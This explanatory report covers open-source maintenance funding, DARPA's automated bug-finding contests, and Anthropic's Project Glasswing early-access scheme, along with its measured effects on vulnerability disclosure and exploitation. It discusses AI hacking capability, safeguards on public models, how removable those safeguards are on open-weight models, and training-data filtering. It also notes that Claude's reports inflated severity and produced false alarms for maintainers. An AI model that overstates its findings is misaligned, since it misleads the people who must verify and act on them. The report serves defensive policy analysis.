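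OSS-Fuzz covered XZ Utils but did not find the backdoor. In 2023, Jia Tan had persuaded OSS-Fuzz's maintainers to switch off a feature in its tests that the backdoor later relied on. Rust would not have helped either, since someone who controls a project can write a backdoor in any language. A second paid maintainer might have made the takeover harder by sharing Collin's work and reviewing Jia Tan's changes.

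Many maintainers are in Collin's position. The Open Source Initiative's *Investing in Open Source sustainability* describes maintainers struggling to find time for their projects alongside full-time jobs, and AI-generated bug reports have recently added to the work. OpenSSL and Rust could outlive their early subsidies because large companies needed them enough to pay. A small compression library has no such customers, so paid work on it usually stops when a grant ends. Public funders can also lose interest. In 2024 the European Commission left out Next Generation Internet, a scheme that had funded many open-source projects, from its draft research plans for the following year.

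### Public and company funds in 2026

Two newer funds pay more directly for maintenance. Google and Microsoft started Alpha-Omega with $5 million in February 2022, two months after Log4Shell, according to Alpha-Omega's *Reports*. In 2023 it gave just over $2.8 million to eight organisations, according to OpenSSF. AWS, Amazon's cloud business and an Alpha-Omega funder, says the grants pay for work including full-time security engineers, audits and better release tools. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced another $12.5 million from seven companies and subsidiaries, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, for Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF to manage. By September Alpha-Omega was supporting an engineer at the Rust Foundation to work on how programmers receive Rust software.

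Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency invested over €23 million of public money in 60 projects between 2022 and 2024, according to GitHub's *We need a European Sovereign Tech Fund*. That averages just under €400,000 per project. heise online's *More than funding* reports that the agency's fund had received 500 applications for a total of €114 million, nearly five times what it had made available. The agency has also granted €1 million to help Let's Encrypt prepare for quantum computers, ISRG announced.

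The agency's supporters now want a similar fund for the whole EU. In May 2026, OpenForum Europe's *European Industry and Civil Society Call for Open Source Maintenance Funding* (2026) asked the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, for one. GitHub's proposal would have the fund run by either a central EU institution or a group of member states that pay first and apply for EU money afterwards. Either way, the fund would first identify the open-source software that Europe most depends on. XZ Utils was on most Linux servers, but few people outside the project knew who maintained it.

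## DARPA's contests for automated bug finding and repair

Few people have the skill to find a software flaw and repair it safely. DARPA has held two contests for machines that do both without human help. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, from 2014 to 2016, machines attacked and defended programs written for the contest. In the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025, teams used large language models to find and fix flaws in real open-source software.

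### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA ran the first contest on DECREE, a simplified operating system that lets programs make only seven kinds of request to it, compared with several hundred on Linux. About 100 teams entered, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas in August 2016. Each team's machine received the same unfamiliar programs, patched its own copies and attacked its opponents'. The final ran for 96 rounds in about nine hours, according to Lunge Technology's archive of the event, *Cyber Grand Challenge*.

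ForAllSecure, a Pittsburgh company that grew out of more than a decade of research at Carnegie Mellon, won with a system called Mayhem. It used symbolic execution, a technique that treats a program's input as an algebraic unknown and works out which values would send the program down a given path. Mayhem won even though it crashed more than halfway through the contest (Zurier, *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*, 2016). The first prize was $2 million (Infosecurity Magazine, *Mayhem the Hacker-Bot Wins $2M DARPA Challenge*, 2016). Mayhem was also the first machine invited to the hacking tournament at DEF CON, a hacker convention (DARPA, 2016). It finished last there, though it was ahead of some human teams for part of the event.

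ForAllSecure then turned Mayhem into a commercial product whose customers include the US Defense Department, whereas the driverless vehicle races had largely failed to produce anything the military used. But the first bug-finding contest was still a long way from protecting ordinary software. *ATLANTIS* (2025), a technical report on the system that won the second contest, describes the first as a proof of concept "on a contrived computer architecture".

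### How the AI Cyber Challenge worked

DARPA ran the second contest with ARPA-H, the US government's agency for ambitious health research. Criminals had been locking hospitals' computers and demanding ransoms. ARPA-H committed $20 million for prizes and for putting the technology to use, according to its *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. The contest offered more than $29 million in prizes in total, according to DARPA (2025). Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI gave technical help and free credits.

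In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the 2025 final using the entries' source code, the organisers' database and discussions with all seven finalist teams. A semifinal in August 2024 had cut the field from 42 teams to seven. In the final, the teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human intervention and worked through 53 challenges drawn from open-source projects. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws themselves, modelling them on old ones, so that language models could not recall the answers from their training data.

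Most of the systems looked for flaws by combining fuzzing, as in OSS-Fuzz, with a language model that read the code, picked out suspicious places, and wrote short scripts to generate inputs that might trigger a crash there. Even when these inputs failed to cause a crash, they gave the fuzzer better starting points.

Once a system had an input that crashed the program, a language model wrote a patch. The system rebuilt the program, tried the crashing input again, and usually ran the project's own tests to check that everything else still worked. If a step failed, the model got the error message and tried again.

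The scoring rules rewarded repair much more than discovery.

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Input that triggers a flaw | 1 to 2 |
| Working patch | 3 to 6 |
| Correct verdict on a bug report | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle that links findings about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

In the first three rows, the higher figure is for an immediate submission and the lower for a last-minute one. A team that found a flaw immediately got 2 points, or 8 if it also patched the flaw immediately. An attacker needs only the skill in the first row, so the rules pushed teams to spend most of their effort on work of little use to attackers. Unlike in 2016, teams also could not score by attacking each other.

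Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won with 392.8 points, only a fifth of which came from finding flaws. Team 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-best score for finding flaws, but a bug in the code that submitted its patches lost it most of its patch points, and it came sixth.

The rules also penalised wrong submissions. A team with 90% of its submissions correct on a challenge lost almost nothing, a team with 50% correct lost 6% of its points, and a team with 40% correct lost 13%. These figures fit a multiplier of

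1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

where *r* is the share of correct submissions. This is quite lenient, since a maintainer who received one wrong patch for every right one would probably stop reading them. But it still decided second place. The security company Theori would have finished ahead of another one, Trail of Bits, if only 32% of its patches had not been correct. The difference in prize money was $1.5 million.

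### What the seven systems found

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 of 59 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 of 59 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

A recount by the organisers put the number of planted flaws in the final at 63. Some sources give 70, the figure announced at the award ceremony and still shown in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides of DARPA's programme manager, Carney. The recount did not change how many flaws teams found and patched, but it raised the shares found and patched from 77% and 61% to 86% and 68%. Teams patched 80% of the flaws they found. DARPA's corrected announcement, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), mistakenly gives that figure as 68% in one place, which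 is the share of all planted flaws that teams patched.

The teams also patched 11 of the 18 real flaws, and all 11 were in Java programs. Working from the full records, Zhang and colleagues count 25 real flaws and 12 patches. Most of the real flaws in Java code made a program run out of memory or stack space, which it uses to keep track of unfinished steps. An attacker could use such a flaw to crash a hospital's server, but usually not to steal its records.

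DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per successful task, which could be a finding, a patch, a verdict on a report or a bundle. This figure makes the systems look cheaper than they were. The teams spent $359,000 in total, so an average of $152 implies about 2,360 successes, more than the seven teams could have achieved by completing every task once for every flaw. That count almost certainly includes repeats, as one team alone submitted over 1,200 inputs for a single planted flaw. The top three teams each spent roughly $2,000 to $3,000 per flaw that they correctly linked to a patch, which is still cheap compared with hiring an expert for several weeks.

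The improvement since the semifinal is also hard to interpret, because the two rounds used different software and flaws. In the semifinal, a system had to find a flaw itself before it could score for patching it, but the organisers dropped this rule for the final. Teams also had another year to work on their systems, and the language models had improved. Carney lists the three models each finalist used most, and seven of the nine distinct models listed came out after the semifinal.

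### Better systems or better models?

To find out what the teams had added, Zhang and colleagues tried simpler tools on the same 63 planted flaws. Ordinary fuzzing, with no language model, found 34. To test patching, they gave each tool the crashing input and allowed it three runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding tool, correctly fixed 33 flaws using a model from early 2025. A minimal patching program fixed 31, and together the two fixed 36.

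The seven entries found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed, and correctly patched 16 that neither simple tool could fix. Zhang and colleagues credit language models with most of these additional discoveries, because three of the entries consisted mainly of basic fuzzing and a language model and still found several of the flaws. For example, a model can read how a program unpacks a compressed file and write a file that unpacks correctly, which random changes almost never produce. Much of the ability therefore came from AI companies' general research, and the teams worked out how to apply it.

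The teams' systems also missed nine flaws that the simple tools could patch, often because of unreliable engineering. One challenge used Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, and preparing it for testing took up about a terabyte of disk space. The systems from Trail of Bits and Theori had been doing well until then but soon stopped scoring, probably because their disks filled up. Another team's system ran out of memory and never recovered. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system which reliably applied the simple tools would have finished in the top three.

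General models soon caught up on patching. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (February 2026) tested newer coding tools on the same flaws, with no special instructions. The best fixed about 45 of the 63, slightly more than the 43 that all seven entries had patched between them. The choice of model mattered more than the software around it. The comparison with the contest entries favours the newer tools, which received the crashing input and worked on one flaw at a time, while the contest systems had to find the flaws and handle many challenges at once.

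Specialised design may still help. *Prism* (2026) describes a specialised system that fixed 77 of 92 flaws from the contest (84%), a rate at least 27 percentage points higher than those of the tools it was compared with. It is hard to tell how much of that difference came from the design without knowing which models those tools used.

The contest probably sped up the development of complete systems that find, confirm and repair flaws, but by months rather than years. About half a year after the final, an off-the-shelf tool could patch flaws about as well as the contest's systems. Others were also working on the problem without a prize to win. In 2024, for example, Google used AI-written tests to find an old flaw in OpenSSL. The contest's more lasting contribution may be the experience its teams gained in running these systems unattended and checking their output.

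People still need to check the patches. Even the two highest-scoring teams got 16 to 21% of their patches wrong. The best tool in the 2026 test had a similar error rate among patches that had passed every automatic check. One patch in the earlier tests stopped an image library from crashing but made it draw the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. A common mistake is to enlarge a memory buffer when the real error is in calculating how much to write. Such a patch can hide a flaw from tools that would otherwise have found it.

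### From the contest to real software

The rules required all seven finalists to release their systems as open source. Four did so on the day of the awards, and the rest were due within weeks. But more than half a year later, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) described the systems as "largely unusable outside their original teams". The winning system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 rented machines and relied on a cloud set-up that the organisers shut down after the final. Some other teams released versions or instructions for running their systems on a single computer, but nobody could easily combine one team's fuzzer with another's patching tool.

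Chin and colleagues, several of them from Team Atlanta, built a common framework to fix this. Adapting the three main flaw-finding parts of Atlantis then took about eight working days. They ran the adapted version on eight open-source projects, using one machine and spending at most $50 on language models for each. The system found ten new flaws, three of them severe. When they wrote up the work, maintainers had fixed three of the ten, confirmed another, and not responded to the other six.

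This suggests that DARPA could have made the released systems much more useful at little extra cost. It paid for results on its own cloud setup, so teams had little reason to make their systems run anywhere else. A prize for the best system that an outsider could install on an ordinary server would have given them a reason.

DARPA did more to encourage adoption than it had in its vehicle contests. DARPA and ARPA-H set aside another $1.4 million for finalists. The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* reported that the money was for teams that deployed their technology in critical infrastructure projects. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database software SQLite, and had earned $830,000. The remaining $570,000 went unclaimed.

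Many of the 83 flaws were in software that hospitals and utilities rely on, but few of these organisations worked with the teams directly. Theori had signed agreements with "fewer than five" infrastructure operators. Tyler Nighswander, a Theori researcher, told Cybersecurity Dive that some operators did not understand how the tools would work on their systems, some thought their own security staff were enough, and others were interested but could not get permission. Trail of Bits had more success in a project with the US health department, which has fixed many flaws in medical devices.

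DARPA hopes that fixing shared open-source components will protect operators who never join a programme, because equipment makers build these components into their products. This is plausible, but a hospital benefits only when the manufacturer adopts the repaired component and someone updates the device. Many infrastructure operators struggle to test updates on their unusual equipment, and some cannot install them at all, so a patch written in 45 minutes may take years to protect them.

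### Cheap tools for defenders and attackers

The finalists argue that cheap, open tools can help far more defenders than AI companies' most advanced models can. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a company using Claude to look for flaws might spend $50,000 or $75,000 without realising it and get little useful information. The finalists' systems are available to anyone, whereas Anthropic decided not to release its Claude Mythos Preview model publicly.

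The $50 runs of Atlantis support the claim about cost, but nobody has shown that the cheap tools find equally serious flaws in the same software. Theori, one of the finalists, also has a commercial interest, since it sells its system as a service. The finalists' tools also depend on the companies the finalists criticise. About 94% of the teams' spending on language models in the final went to Anthropic and OpenAI. If those companies raise prices or block security work, the open tools become more expensive or less capable.

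Releasing the systems openly gives attackers the same access as defenders. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could adapt the systems to generate attacks automatically, but argue that they benefit defence overall because they also make repairs. Attackers have little use for the repairs, but they could use the bug-finding part, which produces inputs that crash a program. A crash is often the first step towards breaking into a program, although turning it into control of a machine takes further work.

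Attackers can also use the tools on the same software. The framework that Chin and colleagues built works with the projects in OSS-Fuzz, whose set-up files are public. A skilled criminal group could spare eight working days to adapt a difficult system more easily than a volunteer could. The teams' released code was hard to use, and this may have held back defenders more than attackers.

The organisers gave defenders a head start on the real flaws found during the final by reporting them privately to maintainers, usually with a 90-day disclosure deadline like OSS-Fuzz's. The released tools give defenders no such head start on flaws found later, unless defenders run the tools first.

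Manufacturers have a more lasting advantage with their own closed products. A company that makes infusion pumps has their source code, while an attacker usually has only the binary code (the machine instructions stored on the device), which is much harder for language models to analyse. Trail of Bits had to build an entirely new system to analyse medical devices from their binary code, but a manufacturer could run the existing tools on its source code.

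## Early access to frontier models for software defenders

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it would not release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public, citing the model's skill at hacking. Instead, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. The scheme, Project Glasswing, is the most direct test so far of whether defenders can use a lead in AI. Unlike DARPA, which had to pay teams to build bug-finding systems, Anthropic already had a general model that could find bugs and only had to decide who could use it first.

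### Who got access

Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws came from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026). Anthropic did not train it specifically for this task. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models, found that Mythos Preview solved 73% of its expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve a year earlier. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts, though nobody was defending the network.

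The scheme began on 7 April with twelve launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. More than 40 other organisations, which Anthropic did not name, also got access at launch. IBM joined in May, and on 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Companies controlled from China or Russia could not join, because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models.

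Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Partners could use the credits to write fixes as well as to find flaws. Still, the credits were worth up to 25 times as much as the donations to groups that support open-source maintainers.

Anthropic picked its partners, whereas OpenAI vets security professionals through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Those who pass get less restricted versions of its models, while the public versions limit high-risk security work. Vetting can give access to consultants and small security teams that Anthropic would never have picked, but it also gives impostors more chances to get in. Nobody has measured the effect of OpenAI's programme on software security, so the evidence on early access comes almost entirely from Glasswing.

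In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. As examples, Techzine cites Cloudflare, which found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and Mozilla, which fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. These early figures are the participants' own, and all except Mozilla's count flaws found, though finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it.

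### Disclosures by the partner companies

Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, used public records to test what the partners achieved. He collected the 176,384 vulnerabilities that received a CVE number and became public between January 2024 and October 2026, added 720 that appear only in China's national database, and matched each to the companies whose products it affected. For his main test, he compared 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms over the six months before and the six months after the launch.

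Chinese firms are a useful comparison because none of them could get the model at any point. Many also make similar products, such as phones, routers and operating systems. They did have Chinese AI models, which were considerably weaker at this work, so the comparison measures what Mythos Preview added to the AI that was otherwise available. The model behind the comparison is

log(1 + *N*) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

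where *N* is the number of flaws disclosed in a firm's products in a month. The firm effect allows for lasting differences such as size, and the month effect allows for anything that changed for every firm at once. β then measures how much faster disclosures grew at firms with access. The estimate is 0.784, and since e^0.784 is about 2.2, disclosures more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms. A Glasswing firm had averaged 29 disclosures a month before the launch, so this comes to about 36 extra.

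Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose about two and a half times. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much as those of flaws that make a program crash. The firms do not seem to have been publishing a backlog of old reports, since the median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22.

The size of the effect depends a good deal on the comparison.

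| Comparison | Rise in Glasswing firms' disclosures |
|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | About 120% |
| Same, allowing Glasswing firms their own growth trend | About 100% |
| 27 large or well-known Chinese technology firms | About 90% |
| 26 large firms outside China, to May 2026 only | About 40% |
| 267 Chinese firms, with a pretend launch a year earlier | None |

The last row is a check on the method using a pretend launch, which would also have shown an effect if Glasswing firms had always tended to pull ahead of Chinese ones.

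The 40% figure is probably the most relevant for a funder. The 26 firms outside China could buy the best public models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so this figure comes closest to measuring what early access adds to the benefit every Western firm gets from public models. It is also the least certain of the four estimates, and it may be too low. It covers only April and May, because some of the 26 firms may have joined Glasswing in June, and the gap between Glasswing and Chinese firms was much smaller in those two months than it later became. Some of the 26 may also have been among the unnamed organisations that got the model at launch, which would make the partners' advantage look smaller than it was.

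The comparison with Chinese firms also has problems. The average Chinese firm in the sample disclosed less than one flaw a month. Chinese law also requires companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they share abroad. Mosk found no sign that China had tightened these rules around the launch. For example, there was no change in the share of flaws in Chinese products that were published by independent organisations, which do not need the manufacturer's cooperation.

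Who found the flaws is a further reason for caution. The average Glasswing firm went from publishing about four internally found flaws a month to 32, which is the clearest sign that the model itself contributed. But these internal finds account for only about a third of the total rise, or two fifths if flaws with no credited finder are included. Reports from outsiders, who did not have Mythos Preview, roughly tripled. Most came from people with no credited finds in 2024, and many of the outsiders were presumably using public models. Early access clearly sped up the partners' own searches, but other causes probably contributed to the doubling.

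### Did the repairs keep up?

If AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them, the extra discoveries only add to a backlog. Mosk looked for such a backlog in two places. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and passes them to manufacturers, records when it reported each flaw and when the manufacturer released a fix. Glasswing firms took no longer than before to fix these flaws, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The median time for Linux distributors such as Debian and Red Hat to ship users a fix for a Glasswing firm's flaw stayed at one day.

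This is good news, but both measures usually miss flaws that companies have found but not yet fixed, because companies tend to keep these secret. The extra disclosures by the 13 firms come to about 470 a month. Anthropic and its partners said they had found over 10,000 serious flaws within the first several weeks. At 470 a month, publishing 10,000 flaws would take about 21 months. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of organisations, but it suggests that most of the flaws the partners found in the spring were still unfixed in the autumn.

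Anthropic came to the same view early on. In its May update, it said that progress used to be limited by finding vulnerabilities and was now limited by verifying, disclosing and patching them.

### A lower share of exploited flaws, but the same number

Defenders benefit from finding a flaw only if an attacker would otherwise have used it. Mosk therefore measured exploitation, using two catalogues of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, one from the US government's cybersecurity agency and one from VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms. Most of the fall was in zero-days, flaws that attackers are already using when the public first learns of them.

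The number of exploited flaws did not change, however. Before the launch, the 13 firms together disclosed about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited six or seven of them, or 1.7%, within three months. If the firms disclose another 470 flaws a month and attackers exploit none of them, the same six or seven make up 0.8% of 850. The share falls by more than half, but the firms' customers suffer as many attacks as before. Mosk calls this dilution and describes the fall in the share as "suggestive rather than established".

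The unchanged number is somewhat reassuring about the risk. No wave of attacks followed the doubling in published flaws, even though the number of flaws with publicly available attack code rose by about two thirds. More published flaws could have led to more attacks, because publishing a flaw tells attackers about it and many users install fixes slowly. This may not have happened because attackers have limited time and already have more known flaws than they can use.

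The number of zero-days does not show that Glasswing prevented any attacks. If the partners had been finding flaws that attackers were about to use, the number should eventually fall, and so far it has not. Perhaps the partners mostly fixed flaws that no attacker would ever have found. Or perhaps they prevented some future attacks, but attackers were still using flaws they had discovered before April, in which case the benefit will take a year or more to appear.

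The data can't yet distinguish between these possibilities. The comparison with firms outside China covers only flaws published in April and May, when about 13 exploited flaws would be expected. By chance alone, that figure could easily have been 9 or 17. The estimates rule out a doubling of attacks, but they would not have detected a fall of a quarter. The comparison with China also relies on little data, because attackers exploited only eight Chinese flaws within three months of publication over the whole window. Attacks on Chinese routers and cameras usually become known much later.

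Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, reached a similar view looking at the whole market. In an August interview on the podcast Open Source Security (2026), he said that the number of CVEs was far higher than a year earlier, but the number of exploited flaws was not growing. This is weak confirmation, because both analyses rely partly on VulnCheck's catalogue.

### Where the outside researchers went

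Large software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. These outsiders faced new competition when the companies' own staff began finding many more flaws. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had reported at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in that software than researchers with no such history, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. They were as likely as before to be active in a given month.

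This may be a benefit that Anthropic did not plan, since companies without the model got more attention from skilled people. The benefit is small, though, because the typical outsider reports very little. The 57% fall amounts to about one fewer flaw every two years for each researcher who had specialised in the Glasswing companies. Part of the decline may also have begun before the launch, since these researchers were already reporting gradually fewer flaws in Glasswing software during 2025.

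Firms without access may still fall behind. Two Chinese router makers, Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for more than half of the flaws the study counts among larger Chinese vendors. People in many countries own such routers, and attackers have used them to build networks of infected devices. By excluding Chinese companies, Anthropic limited who could use a powerful hacking tool, but it also left these routers' owners without the protection that Cisco's customers got.

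### Reports to open-source projects

Results look much worse for open-source software. Anthropic itself uses its models to search open-source projects. It publishes a running count on a dashboard and lists individual findings in a ledger. Anthropic (2026) gives the following figures for 2 November.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
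| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly, without that review | 3,225 |
| Fixed in a release by the maintainers | 629 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) takes a harsh view of these numbers. It notes that the ledger marks only 217 findings as fixed, 0.6% of the candidates, and that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates in two months while recording just 15 more fixes. By VulnCheck's count, 442 of the year's 93,450 CVEs (about 0.5%) credit Anthropic, and attackers have exploited two of them. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and a reputation for deflating other companies' claims helps its business, but that doesn't make its numbers wrong.

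*Glasswing* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, checked the critics' figures against the dashboard and showed that some of the criticism rests on the least favourable ones. The figure of 217 counts findings marked "fixed" in the ledger, while the dashboard's 629 also includes flaws that maintainers repaired without replying to Anthropic. The choice of figure matters most for the trend. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) noted in September that the dashboard showed 421 fixes. By that measure, maintainers fixed 208 more flaws in the following two months, rather than 15, so repairs had not stalled.

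The fix rate also depends on which flaws are counted. About 28,400 of the candidates have been neither reviewed by outsiders nor reported to maintainers, who cannot fix flaws they don't know about. Maintainers have fixed 12% of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic has reported, which is still low but twenty times the rate that VulnCheck's figures imply.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a figure of 5,276 "validated" flaws. This is the ledger's 7,349 entries minus 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Many of those entries went to maintainers without any review, so the figure doesn't show how many flaws are real.

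Anthropic's own measure of quality also makes the results look better than they are. The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, but that includes flaws somebody had already reported and real bugs that the maintainers see no need to fix. Anthropic also sends the findings that look most serious for review first, so the rest may be worse. Claude overstates severity too. Garrity found that, among findings that maintainers had also rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

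### The review bottleneck and the burden on maintainers

Before Anthropic reports a serious flaw, it usually asks one of six security firms to reproduce the problem, judge its severity and write a report. It calls this human review "the rate limiting step". Reporting is also slow after the review. By November, the firms had confirmed about 4,100 more flaws than Anthropic had passed on through this route, a gap Anthropic attributes to limited capacity.

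Delay is risky because other people are searching the same code. By September, maintainers had patched 18 of the published findings before Anthropic told them. Duplicates in the ledger then rose from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months. Some may be repeats within Anthropic's own list, but VulnCheck thinks other researchers increasingly found the flaws first. If researchers can find these flaws with public tools, criminals can too.

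In October Anthropic tried to get around the bottleneck with a scanner modelled on Google's OSS-Fuzz. Maintainers can request a scan of their project and sort through the results themselves, and those who want everything can get the unreviewed findings in bulk. This gets warnings out faster, but it moves the work of checking them from paid security firms to maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

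Daniel Stenberg, who maintains cURL, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, reported that he received five "confirmed" findings from Mythos Preview in May. Hours of checking showed that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a low-severity vulnerability. By November, Anthropic had sent him 45 more reports. According to VulnCheck, cURL had published 34 of them, of which it had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity, and not yet decided on nine.

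cURL may be an unusually hard target, because people have been testing it intensively for years. A neglected library would probably have yielded more serious flaws per report, though it would also have had fewer people to read them. And Anthropic is only one of many senders. Since 26 October cURL has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public posts, because of what KIberblick quotes as an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. That saves the maintainers time, but anyone can now read about those flaws before there is a fix.

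More careful checking seems to help. KIberblick runs a small AI search that verifies every finding and attaches evidence before reporting it. Maintainers have fixed 80% of the 120 flaws it reported to 15 projects. The sample is tiny and comes from an organisation with its own tool to promote, and the projects may have been easier to work with. But the difference between 80% and 12% is large enough to suggest that a funder could get more repairs by paying for verification than for more searching.

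### Why the two analyses disagree

Mosk and VulnCheck largely describe different schemes. Mosk measures flaws in the products of 13 large firms, whoever found them, while VulnCheck measures what Anthropic reported to open-source projects. When Microsoft or Cisco uses Mythos Preview to find and repair a flaw in its own product, Anthropic's ledger does not list it.

The two groups had similar models but very different resources for using them. Microsoft has the source code, engineers whose job is to fix it, and a fixed monthly date for releasing fixes. It doesn't need to convince a stranger that the flaw is real. A volunteer who gets a report from Anthropic has to understand it, check it, write a fix and publish a release, usually in the evening. There is weak evidence of the same pattern within the 13 firms. The estimated effect is largest when the Linux Foundation, the only launch partner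 that mainly supports open-source projects, is excluded, so disclosures there probably rose less than elsewhere.

Early access therefore sped up defence most at companies that were already good at it. This is still valuable because their products are on billions of devices. But those products also contain open-source components, and if nobody has time to repair a flaw in one of them, the companies' customers are at risk too.

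### How long the lead lasted

The answer depends on which attackers one has in mind.

| Who else got a similar model | When | Time since the launch |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's customers: GPT-5.5, somewhat weaker, with limits on risky use | 23 April 2026 | 2 weeks |
| The general public: Claude Fable 5, with safeguards | 9 June 2026 | 2 months |
| Anyone who downloads it: Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model | November 2026 | 7 months |

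On ExploitBench, a test of whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57.2 and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7. Two months after the launch, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, for general use, with safeguards that passed some risky requests to a weaker model. From then on, the partners' advantage over an ordinary criminal depended on how well those safeguards worked rather than on who had an account.

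The lead that early access gives defenders really ends when open-weight models catch up, because users can remove those models' safeguards and no company can withdraw them. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

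The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. Someone who wants to attack many targets may care more about cost than about a few months of progress.

AISI warned that its July estimate did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. British and American government tests of Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave some reason in July to hope that it would take longer. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put the model "significantly below" the newest frontier models. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports scores of 32.2% for Kimi K3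 and an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

Moonshot closed much of that distance within a few months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's next model matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest security model of June, on three new simulated networks with better defences. Moonshot released the model in October and its weights in November, four to five months after Mythos 5. AISI concludes that the gap "has broadly held". Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach this level, so defenders who had Mythos Preview at the April launch had a lead of about seven months over people using open-weight models, and partners who had started several weeks before the launch had about eight.

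Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on simulated networks, though neither model finished AISI's hardest one. The partners mainly looked for unknown flaws in source code, and the network results do not prove that Kimi K3.1 Pro is as good at that. The lead in finding flaws may therefore have lasted somewhat longer.

When Moonshot introduced the model, it said it had deliberately reduced the model's hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot noticed hacking ability had risen as it trained the model further, which nobody had intended. It therefore removed security-related material from two stages of training and kept the general programming tasks. On Moonshot's own test of writing working attacks, a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version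 solved 81.0%.

That is a rare direct measurement of what filtering achieves, and the effect is small. The failure rate doubled, but a criminal can try again or pick another target. Moonshot's release policy may matter more than the filtering. Moonshot says that its open-weight models should not be the most capable models available for hacking, and that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If every open-weight developer followed such a rule, defenders could count on a lead of at least three months, but a single developer that ignored it would end that lead for everyone.

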